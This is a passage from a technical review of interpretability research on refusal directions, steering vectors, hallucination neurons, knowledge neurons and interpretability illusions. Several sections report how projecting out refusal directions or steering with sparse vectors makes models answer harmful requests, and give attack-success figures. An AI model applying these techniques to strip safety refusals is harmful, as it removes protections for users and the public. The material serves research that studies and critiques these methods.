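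| Steering | Qwen 2.5 7B, average | Worst | Qwen 2.5 14B, average | Worst | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5 | 43.5 | 9.0 | 20.6 | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| Original vector | 35.0 | 63.5 | 26.8 | 59.5 | 12.5 | 51.2 |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6 | 61.4 | 18.8 | 35.9 | 10.8 | 51.4 |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7 | 29.5 | 7.5 | 20.3 | 2.3 | 8.3 |

Removing the standard refusal direction undid 13% to 45% of the average increase in successful attacks. Removing the learned direction undid all of it in the Qwen models and over 90% in Llama, while largely preserving the effect on the trait. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the corrected vector left the model safer than it was without steering, because the search objective also rewarded extra refusals of harmful prompts.

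The crude-edit explanation is a good answer to the results on trait vectors, because a self-awareness vector weakens refusal mostly through a removable component that self-awareness does not need. It also fits much of what O'Brien and colleagues found, since the philosophy feature did as much damage as the refusal feature. It accounts for some of the side effects in SteeringSafety, which changed with the method and shrank when the team filtered out disruptive edits. Feng and colleagues partly separated evaluation awareness from refusal, as a later section describes, which is further evidence that a more careful edit can separate behaviours.

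It does not explain the weight comparisons, where the overlap came from ordinary training, not steering. It also does not explain the failures of over-refusal steering, where the edit changes the intended behaviour but the model represents disguised harmful requests much like harmless ones. Li and Kasneci checked only attack success, false refusals and the trait they were steering, so a vector that is safe by their tests could still change sycophancy, political views or the other behaviours that SteeringSafety found most sensitive.

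## How concentrated the refusal signal is

Refusal could depend on only a few components, even if it shares them with other abilities. A small set would be easier to study and perhaps to edit. Published figures range from about 200 neurons to half of the hidden state's coordinates, but the units and tests differ.

Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026) weakened refusal by editing 0.1% of MLP neurons (*Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*). Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for safety regions in the weights (*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*). Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) studied which blocks write the refusal direction (*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*). Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced how a steering vector's effect travels through later layers (*What Drives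 Representation Steering?*).

| Study | Units found | Out of | Behaviour | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | About 200 neurons, counted per token position | All MLP neurons | Subject-verb agreement | Set all other neurons to their averages |
| Chen and colleagues | 20,000 neurons (2.9–5.7%) | All MLP neurons | Safe replies | Patch them into a model without safety training |
| Herring and colleagues | 0.1% of neurons | All MLP neurons | Refusal | Set them to zero |
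| Wei and colleagues | About 3% of weights, or 2.5% of ranks | Weight matrices | Refusal | Remove them |
| Siu and colleagues | 28–48% of blocks | Attention and MLP blocks before the edited layer, plus the embedding | Refusal | Project the refusal direction out of their outputs |
| Siu and colleagues | 51–54% of coordinates | Hidden-state coordinates | Refusal | Limit the projection to them |
| Cheng and colleagues | 8–11% of edges | Connections between components from the steered layer onwards | Steered refusal or compliance | Let steering act only through them |
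| Cheng and colleagues | 4–15% of coordinates | Entries of a steering vector | Steered refusal or compliance | Set the other entries to zero |

The units differ greatly in size. A single MLP block in Llama 3.1 8B contains 14,336 neurons, so a set with 28% of the blocks is not sparse by the standards of a neuron study. The tests also differ. Disabling a few components can break a behaviour that needs many components to work, so disabling 0.1% of neurons might be enough to weaken refusal in a model where restoring it takes 5%.

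Wei and colleagues made an early comparison of neurons and ranks in Llama 2 chat models. They use "neuron" for a single entry of a weight matrix and "ranks" for simple components that add up to a whole matrix. At both levels, after excluding everything important for ordinary tasks, they found a small region that mattered much more for refusal than for those tasks. When they skipped the exclusion and removed the weights that scored highest for safety, the model's general ability collapsed. The 3% figure therefore leaves out most of what refusal shares with ordinary tasks. The parts used for refusal and for ordinary tasks overlapped less in MLP layers than in attention layers.

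### Which blocks write the refusal direction

Siu and colleagues (Siu also led the SteeringSafety benchmark) projected the refusal direction r out of the hidden state at one layer, then split this edit into parts. Because the hidden state x is the sum of the earlier outputs v_c,

x − (r·x)r = Σ (v_c − (r·v_c)r)

so projecting r out of every output separately gives the same result as projecting it out of the sum. The match is not exact in a running model, because an edit to an early block also changes what the later blocks compute. The advantage is that an experimenter can edit some blocks and leave the others alone.

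Trying every combination would take too long, so the team started with all the blocks before the chosen layer and discarded them one at a time. In the first stage, they discarded whichever block contributed least to lowering the component along r on harmful prompts, and stopped before the remaining set achieved less than 95% of the full reduction. In the second stage, they discarded whichever block's removal least reduced the share of harmful requests that the edited model answered, and stopped when any further removal would have lowered that share by more than five percentage points.

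They then tested the final set on new prompts, and also tested editing only the blocks they had discarded. The table compares both edits with the usual edit to the whole hidden state.

| Model | Blocks kept | Effect of editing only these | Effect of editing only the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 13 of 27 (48%) | 88% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 11 of 29 (38%) | 97% | 3.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 10 of 35 (29%) | 101% | 17.8% |
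| Qwen3 4B | 11 of 39 (28%) | 91% | 34.6% |

This is good evidence that refusal is localised in Gemma and Phi. Gemma's two halves are nearly equal in size, yet editing one produces almost all of the effect and editing the other produces almost none. Siu and colleagues conclude that Mistral and Qwen store refusal more redundantly, but some of the remaining effect may have a simpler cause. When the team projected random directions out of these two models, which should change very little, the figures were still 11.2% for Mistral and 10.8% for Qwen. The models probably answer some of the requests without any edit, which would account for most of Mistral's 17.8% but less than a third of Qwen's 34.6%.

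The selected blocks supply only 50–63% of the refusal direction, measured by the difference between their average outputs on harmful and harmless prompts. The largest single contributions come from attention blocks. The MLPs tend to write along r whether or not the prompt is harmful, while several attention blocks write along it much more on harmful prompts. This supports the earlier argument that MLP neurons cannot be the whole mechanism.

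The size of the set also depends on when the search stops. With a looser threshold in the first stage, the sets for Phi, Mistral and Qwen shrank to 20–24% of the blocks, but the share of harmful requests answered fell by 13 to 20 percentage points. With a stricter threshold in the second stage, every set grew by two to four blocks, and that share rose by up to five points. No sharp boundary separates the blocks that matter from the rest, so the 28–48% figure partly reflects how much of the effect the researchers were willing to lose.

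Choosing which blocks to edit can still make an edit less damaging. Editing every earlier block in Phi lowered its MMLU score by 22 points and its GSM8K score by 28, but editing only the selected blocks lowered them by 2.0 and 1.4. In the other three models, neither edit lowered either score by more than three points. The selected-block edit also used only about half of the coordinates, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing blocks.

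### Half the coordinates is close to chance

Siu and colleagues ranked the coordinates of the refusal direction r by size and kept the fewest that together held 95% of its squared length. This took 51–54% of the coordinates, and limiting the projection to them preserved nearly all of its effect. They interpret this as a sign that the hidden state has a privileged basis and that refusal lies close to some of its axes.

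The obvious comparison is with a direction chosen at random, whose coordinates in a high-dimensional space closely follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. Let φ be the density of a standard Gaussian and Φ its cumulative distribution. The coordinates larger than t in absolute value then hold a share of the squared length equal to

2tφ(t) + 2(1 − Φ(t))

Setting this to 0.95 gives t = 0.593. The fraction of coordinates larger than that is

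2(1 − Φ(0.593)) = 0.553

In a random direction, therefore, about 55% of the coordinates, those largest in magnitude, hold 95% of the squared length. The next table compares this figure and the corresponding one for 90% with those for the four refusal directions.

| Share of squared length | Random direction | Gemma 2 2B | Phi-4 Mini | Mistral Small 3.2 | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 44% | 40% | 43% | 43% | 42% |
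| 95% | 55% | 51% | 54% | 54% | 53% |

The refusal directions are only slightly more concentrated than expected by chance. Siu and colleagues describe the coordinates as roughly Gaussian with heavy tails, and count between one and eight outliers per model. This fits the slight preference for the model's own axes that De Varda and colleagues found.

The success of the restricted edit does not show that the kept coordinates are special either. Let r have length one and let S be the set of kept coordinates. If the edit subtracts (r·x)r only within S, the component that remains along r is

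r·x′ = (1 − Σ rᵢ² over S)(r·x) = 0.05(r·x)

The edit removes 95% of the component because S holds 95% of the direction's squared length. The same relationship would hold for any direction in any coordinate system.

Siu and colleagues ran two controls. In one, they kept only the smallest 46–60% of coordinates, and the edit had almost no effect in Gemma and Phi and less than 15% of the full effect in the other two models. This control matches the number of coordinates but not the size of the edit. Its figures imply that the small coordinates held only 5–10% of the squared length, so the edit removed only that share of the component along r. A better-matched control would leave out the largest coordinates. In a Gaussian vector, the largest 0.5% hold as much squared length as the smallest 45%. If particular axes carry refusal, leaving out that 0.5% should weaken the edit far more than leaving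 out the smallest 45%.

The other control was meant to test whether the choice of coordinates matters. The team applied a random rotation Q to the refusal direction, kept as many of the largest coordinates as before, and repeated the edit. The edit had achieved 97–102% of the full edit's effect before the rotation, but achieved 0.6–11.2% after it. They conclude that the sparsity depends on the model's own axes.

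But the control rotated only the direction r and not the hidden states, which turns r into a random direction. In Gemma 2 2B, with 2,304 coordinates, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√2304, or 0.02, with r. Projecting out the rotated direction would therefore do almost nothing, even with every coordinate kept. The control would fail whether or not the model's own axes were special, so it does not rule out the Gaussian baseline.

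A valid version of the test would also rotate the hidden states, restrict the edit to the largest coordinates of the rotated direction, and then rotate everything back. About 55% of the rotated coordinates would again hold 95% of the squared length, so the edit should work about as well as before. Only a clear failure of the edit in this test would support the claim of a privileged basis. The evidence about blocks is unaffected because it does not depend on how the coordinates are chosen.

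### Different vectors, the same connections

Cheng and colleagues studied what happens after the edit in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. In Gemma and Llama, they compared three steering vectors for refusal: the difference in means, a vector trained to make the desired reply more probable, and a vector trained to make the desired reply more probable than the opposite reply. The cosine similarities between these vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42.

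They looked for the edges that carry each vector's effect, where an edge is a connection from one component's output to a later component's input. They ran the model with and without steering on the same text. For each edge, they estimated how far switching it to its steered value would push the next-token scores towards the steered reply. To make this estimate, they averaged gradients over ten steering strengths between zero and full. To cover whole replies, they repeated the estimate at every position where the steered and unsteered models preferred different tokens.

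They then steered the model while holding all but the highest-scoring edges at their unsteered values. For the difference-in-means direction, recovering 85% of the effect on the scores took 900 of Gemma's 8,790 edges, 13,500 of Llama's 124,441 and 16,100 of Qwen's 195,865, which is close to 10% in each model. The remaining edges recovered almost nothing, and random circuits twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect.

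The three vectors' circuits overlapped by about 90%, measured as a share of the smaller circuit. A circuit found with one vector also carried most of the effect of the other two.

Vectors that point in different directions can share a circuit if later layers respond to only part of each. For example, s₁ = (1, 2, 0) and s₂ = (1, 0, 2) have a cosine of 0.2, but they have the same effect if later layers respond only to the first coordinate. Real steering vectors overlap enough for this to be possible, since even a cosine of 0.10 is about five times what two random vectors of the same dimension would typically have.

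The circuit may be less specific to refusal than the result suggests. The team trained two of the three vectors to produce harmful answers, using replies it had generated by steering with the third, the difference in means, so all three had similar targets. Wollschläger and colleagues' search for refusal directions had the same weakness. The team also did not compare the circuits with one for another behaviour, so some of the shared edges could be general routes that any strong steering at that layer would use.

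Refusal steering works mostly by changing the information that attention heads pass on, and hardly at all by changing which tokens they read from. A head's queries and keys determine which earlier tokens it reads from, and its values determine what information it takes from them. When Cheng and colleagues froze every head's selection of tokens during steering, the effect on replies fell by only 8.8% on average. Freezing the values reduced it by 64%.

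The researchers also converted the change that steering makes to each head's output into scores for words. With the vector trained on desired replies, one head in Gemma promoted "prohibition" and "forbidding", although the vector itself gave no meaningful words. Chen's safety neurons promoted food words and brackets instead. The comparison is informal because the researchers picked the displayed words by hand from each head's top 20.

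### Compressible and redundant at once

If much of a steering vector has no effect on later layers, most of its coordinates should be unnecessary. Cheng and colleagues tested this by setting to zero either the coordinates with the least estimated effect on the reply, those with the smallest values, or a random selection. The table gives the percentage of 100 harmful requests that Gemma 2 2B answered harmfully when steered away from refusal with the difference in means. The figure was 80% with the full vector and 0% without steering.

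| Coordinates removed | Least estimated effect | Smallest values | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 76% | 82% | 75% |
| 53% | 80% | 79% | 52% |
| 84% | 77% | 61% | 12% |
| 95% | 76% | 18% | 14% |
| 98% | 38% | 8% | 3% |

Across the three models, the researchers could remove about 85–96% of the coordinates and keep most of the effect when they chose which ones to remove by estimated effect. They could remove up to about 80% when they removed the smallest values, and up to about 40% when they removed coordinates at random. The first result suggests that a few coordinates carry the signal, but the last suggests that it is spread widely.

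The gap between removing random coordinates and removing the smallest ones is roughly what one would expect from the squared length each removes. Removing a random 40% of the coordinates removes 40% of the squared length on average. In a Gaussian vector, the smallest 80% of coordinates hold 35% of the squared length, so the two edits are about equally severe. Consistent with this, the table shows that removing the smallest 84%, which hold 42% of the squared length in a Gaussian vector, left 61% of requests answered. That is between the results for random removals of 33% and 53%.

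Length cannot explain why choosing by estimated effect works so much better. With 95% of the coordinates removed, the two selective methods kept the same number, but the model answered 76% of requests under one and 18% under the other. Later layers must be much more sensitive to some coordinates than to others. This is better evidence of concentration than the ranking by size. However, the team did not repeat the test in a rotated coordinate system, so the result does not show that the model's own axes are special.

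A signal can be both compressible and redundant if its parts contribute unequally and their total is more than the model needs. Suppose steering changes the reply whenever the coordinates' contributions add up to more than 35. Ten coordinates contribute 6 each and another hundred contribute 0.4 each, for a total of 100. The ten large contributors add up to 60, so steering still works if an experimenter discards the other 91% of the vector. It also works with only the hundred small contributors, which add up to 40. Removing a random 40% of all the coordinates leaves about 60, which is still enough, but removing a random 84% leaves about 16, and steering fails.

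In this example, a small set is sufficient but not necessary, and the same could be true of blocks. When Siu's team began the second stage of their search, leaving any single block out of the edit made almost no difference. They could identify the important blocks only after discarding many others. In Qwen, editing only the discarded blocks could also produce part of the effect.

How redundant the coordinates appear also depends on how strongly the experimenter steers. If the threshold in the example were 70 instead of 35, neither the ten large contributors nor a random 60% of the coordinates would be enough. Cheng and colleagues did not compare their reduced vectors with the full vector at lower strength, so random removal may do little harm only because the full vector is stronger than necessary.

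The number of coordinates needed also depends on whether the vector is used to suppress refusal or induce it. In Llama 3.2 3B, a vector with only nine of its 3,072 coordinates left, chosen by their gradients, still led the model to answer 76% of harmful requests, compared with 85% for the full vector. But when the same nine coordinates were used to induce refusal, the model still answered 96% of harmless requests, compared with 3% under the full vector. As the vectors were made sparser, Qwen 3 8B's also lost the ability to induce refusal before the ability to suppress it, while Gemma's difference-in-means vector lost both at similar levels of sparsity.

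Steering with only a few of the vector's coordinates made the models worse at predicting ordinary text than steering with the full vector, even though it changed far fewer numbers. Llama's perplexity on a general collection of text was 12.0 without steering, 15.8 with the full vector and 20.9 with nine coordinates. Gemma and Qwen showed the same pattern.

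## Whether the units found are unique, and whether finding them shows where to edit

A small set of units can be enough to produce a behaviour without being the only set that could. Researchers who report "the neurons for" a behaviour may be claiming that the units' activity predicts the behaviour, that changing the units changes it, that no other units would do as well, or that these units are the best place to edit. Readers can easily mistake evidence for one of these claims for evidence for all four. Neurons linked to hallucination are a good case for separating the claims, because one team reported such neurons in December 2025 and another separately tested prediction, control and uniqueness in September 2026.

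### Finding hallucination neurons

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, studied six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They had each model answer questions from TriviaQA, a set of short-answer trivia questions, and repeated each question ten times. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong, so that chance variation between replies would not affect the comparison. They used GPT-4o to mark the words in each reply that contained the answer.

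They then measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output. With aⱼ as neuron j's activation and wⱼ as its write vector, the score at one token is

cⱼ = ‖aⱼwⱼ‖ / ‖Σ aₖwₖ‖

They averaged this score over the answer tokens and, separately, over the rest of the reply. They then trained a linear classifier to distinguish the answer tokens of false replies from everything else, including the answer tokens of true replies. Including the non-answer tokens makes the classifier less likely to select neurons that are active throughout a reply.

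Training minimised

prediction error + λ Σ |θⱼ|

where θⱼ is the weight on neuron j. The second term, called an L1 penalty, pushes most weights to exactly zero. Gao and colleagues called the neurons with positive weights H-neurons. These made up between 0.001% and 0.035% of each model's neurons, or about 35 of the 348,160 in Gemma 3 4B.

On new TriviaQA questions, the H-neuron classifiers identified false answers with 70% to 84% accuracy, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers that used the same number of random neurons. The H-neuron classifiers were also more accurate on biomedical questions and, in five of the six models, on questions about things that do not exist. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, where their accuracy on these questions was 43%, compared with 51% for random neurons. In Llama 3.3 70B, a classifier that used at most a few dozen random neurons reached 68% accuracy, so information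 about hallucination must be widespread in the model.

Gao and colleagues proposed that hallucination is one form of over-compliance, a tendency to give users what they ask for at the expense of truth or safety. If so, amplifying H-neurons should also make a model accept false premises, follow misleading text, abandon correct answers when challenged and obey harmful requests. They multiplied the neurons' activations by a factor between 0 and 3 and measured all four behaviours. Compliance generally rose with the factor, by an average of about 3 percentage points per unit in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. The rise was not always steady; in Gemma 3 4B, for example, sycophancy rose and then fell.

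This is some evidence for over-compliance, but the main scaling results have no random-neuron control, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the model in general. The team says that simply suppressing or amplifying these neurons is not enough for effective control, because reducing hallucination must be balanced against helpfulness.

### Why an L1 penalty picks one neuron from a group

An L1 penalty is a poor way to test whether neurons are unique. Suppose two neurons always have the same score x, and the classifier needs a total weight of 1 on x. It can use weights (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.5, 0.5), and the penalty is λ in every case. Any small difference between the scores determines which neuron is kept. If neuron 2's score is 1.01x, it needs a weight of only about 0.99, so the penalty is lowest when the classifier drops neuron 1. In another sample of questions, neuron 1 might have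 the slightly stronger signal and be kept instead.

An L2 penalty, by contrast, grows with the sum of the squared weights, so the classifier splits weight equally between identical neurons. For two such neurons, the weights (1, 0) give a penalty of 1, while (0.5, 0.5) give only 0.5. With ten identical neurons, each gets a weight of 0.1, and an unrelated neuron with a weight of 0.3 would rank above all of them. The two penalties can therefore produce very different rankings from the same signal.

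Neither penalty takes causes into account. If neuron 1 affects the answer and neuron 2 only happens to be active at the same time, an L1 classifier may still select neuron 2. Neuron 2 would detect hallucinations well, but suppressing it would not change the answer.

### The replication and its five diagnostics

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. They used TriviaQA, the biomedical set BioASQ, and NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into a search engine. Unlike in the original search, they fixed the strength of the penalty in advance, labelled whole replies as true or false, and kept every neuron with a non-zero weight, including negative ones. They found between two and nine neurons for each combination of model and dataset.

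False replies could still be detected. In Gemma, the chance that a false reply scored above a true one was 0.81 on TriviaQA, 0.97 on BioASQ and 0.63 on NQ-Open, where guessing would give 0.5. MedGemma's figures were slightly lower. Cavus and colleagues say that their results exceeded the original margins on TriviaQA and BioASQ, but the two sets of margins measure different things. On TriviaQA, the original margin of 0.149 is the H-neurons' lead in accuracy over random neurons, while the new margin of 0.311 is the amount by which the 0.81 above exceeds 0.5. Their balanced accuracy on TriviaQA was 71%, compared with 77% in the original study of the same model.

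They then proposed five diagnostics for any claim that a few neurons carry a behaviour. Three of these use a single dataset to check whether each chosen neuron correlates strongly with neurons outside the set, whether the search finds the same neurons after randomly resampling the training data, and whether an L2 classifier gives high weights to the same neurons. The table shows the results for Gemma. The TriviaQA row comes from a separate run, which selected ten neurons instead of nine.

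| Dataset | Neurons chosen | Correlated above 0.7 with an unchosen neuron | Overlap between resamples | Also ranked highly by L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

Nineteen of the 22 chosen neurons had a close substitute. Cavus and colleagues do not say how many random neurons have one, so close substitutes may be common throughout the model. That would make it even harder to call any neuron unique.

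The overlap between resamples is a Jaccard index, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. For two sets of ten, 0.47 means that they share about six neurons, which is far more than chance would give, but the set still changes between resamples. Chen and colleagues' safety neurons were much more stable, overlapping by more than 95%, though that test varied the random seed in training and not the data. The example of identical neurons predicts the low agreement with L2, so this result is evidence of redundancy and not of a false signal.

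A fourth diagnostic is to compare the neurons found with different datasets and models. In Gemma, the neurons found with TriviaQA and BioASQ had four in common, those found with TriviaQA and NQ-Open had one, and those found with BioASQ and NQ-Open had none. Yet the classifier trained on NQ-Open ranked BioASQ replies with a score of 0.81. This is the most direct evidence against uniqueness, because it shows that two groups of neurons with no overlap can detect the same behaviour. The classifier's cut-off between true and false transferred less well than its ranking, with a balanced accuracy of only 54% on BioASQ.

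A few neurons did recur. Neuron 4146 in layer 16 appeared in Gemma's TriviaQA and BioASQ sets and in MedGemma's BioASQ set. Cavus and colleagues suggest it as a target for further experiments, but they did not ablate it alone.

### Suppressing the neurons lowered accuracy

The remaining diagnostic is a matched random control. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly, with 500 questions and five random seeds per condition.

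| Model and dataset | Unedited | Chosen neurons set to zero | Chosen neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 49.6 | 47.2 | 49.0 | 48.2 |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 48.6 | 47.7 | 46.7 | 50.4 |

If these neurons cause false answers, setting them to zero should raise accuracy, but it lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points in Gemma and 0.9 in MedGemma. These drops do not support the claim that the neurons produce hallucinations, although Cavus and colleagues regard their statistical significance as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect.

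The scoring may explain part of the drop. The judge counted refusals as wrong, so a model that became more willing to say "I don't know" would lose accuracy even if it made fewer false statements. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 50 falsely. After the edit, it answers 48 correctly and 40 falsely, and declines 12. Its accuracy has fallen by two points even though it gives ten fewer false answers. The over-compliance hypothesis predicts a pattern like this, which accuracy alone cannot confirm or rule out.

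The choice of neurons is another possible cause. The replication kept neurons with negative weights, so it may have suppressed some that are more active during true answers. Even a positive weight does not show whether a neuron makes false answers more or less likely, because the score cⱼ measures only the size of its contribution. For example, a neuron that responds to uncertainty and makes the model more cautious would also be active during false answers, and suppressing it would make false answers more common.

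General damage to the model could also explain the results. Doubling the activations also lowered accuracy, and editing random neurons in Gemma lowered it by 1.4 points, more than half of the full drop. The significance test compared the edited model with the unedited one, so it does not show that the remaining 1.0 point is reliable. Cavus and colleagues did not test general ability and say they cannot rule out this explanation.

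Gao and colleagues could not have settled the question with TriviaQA in the original study either, because they chose the strength of the penalty partly to keep TriviaQA accuracy high when they suppressed the neurons. This made them less likely to select a set of neurons whose suppression lowered accuracy.

### Knowledge neurons

Similar problems had already come up in research on factual knowledge. In 2022, Dai and others reported that individual facts, such as the capital of Canada, depend on a few "knowledge neurons". They found them by using gradients to estimate each neuron's effect on the correct answer. Setting these neurons to zero made the correct answer less likely and left other words largely unaffected.

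Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, applied the same method to grammar. In BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, they found one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural words "these" and "those". They found the plural neuron with every pairing of a plural word and a noun they tested. Suppressing it also made BERT less likely to predict other plural words, such as "both" and "several". By the original study's standards, grammar was as localised as facts.

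However, the number of neurons is small partly because the method adjusts its threshold until it has two to five. It will therefore find a handful for almost any behaviour.

The edits also had little effect on the model's final choices. Suppressing the neurons changed at most 5.2% of its grammatical choices. For facts, an evaluation that Niu and colleagues cite found that the method produced the desired answer in 1.7% to 47.9% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Suppressing the plural neuron also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is not a plural word but often comes before plural nouns. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neurons store patterns of which words occur together, not knowledge.

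A more effective editing method, ROME, makes a small change to one MLP's down projection. It changed the targeted answer in at least 96% of cases, but the change did not extend to closely related statements. After an edit that made the model name Rome as Canada's capital, it still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache and a dentist for tooth pain. Changing the answer to one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the edit was made where the fact is stored.

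### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

ROME's developers had chosen which layers to edit using causal tracing, the noise-and-restore method from the Space Needle example. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether it really identifies the best layer. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, already knew. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at several layers and used ROME to insert a false answer at each of those layers. They scored each edit as

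(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the false answer. A score of 1 means that the edited model was certain of it.

The tracing effect at a layer did little to predict how well edits to that layer scored. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's usual choice, and close to zero at most other layers. If facts are easiest to edit where they are stored, it should be positive. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

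A ceiling effect could account for some of this. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But they also tried other kinds of edits, including erasing and strengthening facts, using four editing methods. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points, even though there was much more variation left to explain.

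They suggest that many layers can supply a fact, so an edit at one layer can override information the model has built up at others. Causal tracing would then correctly show where the model carries a fact, but not where best to change it. Causal tracing did help draw attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

Hase and colleagues conclude that a better understanding of a model's mechanisms may not always help people change its behaviour. Niu and colleagues disagree, blaming an incomplete account of the mechanism. They expect that studying attention and MLPs together would make edits more effective. Hase and colleagues' results do not rule that out, because their main experiments traced and edited only MLPs.

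### A direction that uses a dormant pathway

A direction computed as a difference in means gives two identical neurons equal weight, so it avoids the arbitrary selection that is a weakness of the hallucination neurons. But directions are not unique either. Wollschläger and colleagues found several independent refusal directions in one model, and Cheng and colleagues found that three quite different vectors acted through largely the same connections. A direction can also change a model's output through a route the model does not normally use.

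Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network of three neurons. For an input x, the neurons' activations are (x, 0, x), and the output is

y = 0h₁ + 2h₂ + 1h₃ = x

Neuron 1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Neuron 2 could affect the output but is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. Neuron 3 carries the signal.

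Suppose an experimenter runs the network on input 1 and patches in activations from a run on input 5. Patching along a unit vector v changes only the component along v, setting it to its value in the run on input 5. The last row of the table uses v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, an equal mix of neurons 1 and 2.

| What the experimenter patches | Activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
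| Neuron 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Equal mix of neurons 1 and 2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The two runs differ by (4, 0, 4), and the component of this difference along v is (2, 2, 0). The difference in neuron 1 therefore changes neuron 2 from 0 to 2, a value it never takes in a normal run. The mixed direction appears to carry the input, although neither of its neurons does so in the unedited network.

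Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, using sentences that stop just before the name of the person who receives something. For example, if Mary and John go shopping and John gives away some milk, the model should answer "Mary". They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction by gradient descent so that patching along it produces a chosen output. Patching along a direction in one MLP's activations reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while patching all of that MLP's activations slightly increased it. When the team removed the part of the direction that the down projection ignores, the reduction shrank to 13.5%.

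They found an even stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the success of a learned direction does not show that the layer had learned anything about the task.

The same mechanism may explain why ROME works at layers that do not seem to hold the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that ROME's weight edits roughly amount to intervening on one direction of the MLP's activations. Without the part of that direction that has no effect on the down projection's output, the edits scored less than 0.001.

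Hidden-state directions fared better in the same task. Patching a learned direction in the hidden state reduced the preference for the correct name by 140.7%, so the wrong name became more likely on average. Patching the whole hidden state reduced it by 123.6%. After the part of the direction that the relevant attention heads cannot read was removed, the reduction was still 127.5%. Makelov and colleagues argue that hidden-state directions are less prone to the problem because everything that earlier layers computed at that token has to pass through the hidden state, whereas an MLP's activations lie on only one of several routes.

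### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". In their view, such directions are real facts about how the network can represent information. They also argue that the test for illusions fails on Makelov's own example. Neuron 3, which plainly carries the signal, has the direction (0, 0, 1), and patching along it changes the output from 1 to 5. Removing the part that the output ignores leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this vector changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, which is 20% of the original effect.

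The 20% figure depends on not rescaling the shortened vector. Patching along a direction normally uses a unit vector, and rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to length one gives (0, 2, 1)/√5. The difference between the runs has a component of 4/√5 along this vector, so the patch adds (0, 1.6, 0.8) to the activations and raises the output by 4, to 5. Rescaling therefore removes the loss, although Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that it would make the loss larger.

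Rescaling does not fix the test, though. After rescaling, the mixture of neurons 1 and 2 has the same unit vector as neuron 3, so it passes as well. Without rescaling, the mixture keeps 40% of its effect, twice the share that neuron 3 keeps. Neither version identifies the misleading direction in this network. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial here, because rotating the hidden layer can make the mixed direction take the role of neuron 3. They rely on the GPT-2 experiments to show that the problem occurs in practice.

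Wu and colleagues question those experiments too. Patching the MLP direction changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, although the model gets 91.6% of these sentences right. They consider this a failure to find any relevant structure, and report that DAS reached about 85% in their own work on another model. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to one answer, so a large shift from one component matters even if it rarely changes the answer. That is reasonable, but it does not explain why patching the whole MLP had almost no effect. The comparison with the whole layer is the strongest evidence that the learned direction does something the layer normally does not.

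### Learned directions that do more than the whole state

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, made that comparison systematically. Let Δ be the difference between two runs' hidden states at some location, and let g be the gradient of the output there. To a first approximation,

effect of patching the whole state = g·Δ

effect of patching along a unit vector d = (g·d)(d·Δ)

The effects of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole state. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the combined effect of the others opposes it.

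Makelov's network, for which the formulas are exact, shows how large the excess can be. With g = (0, 2, 1) and Δ = (4, 0, 4), patching all three neurons raises the output by 4, from 1 to 5. The most effective direction lies halfway between g and Δ, at about (0.44, 0.55, 0.71), and raises the output by 8.3, to 9.3, which the network would never output for an input of 5. A method that selects for larger effects will choose this direction, even though it represents the input less faithfully than neuron 3.

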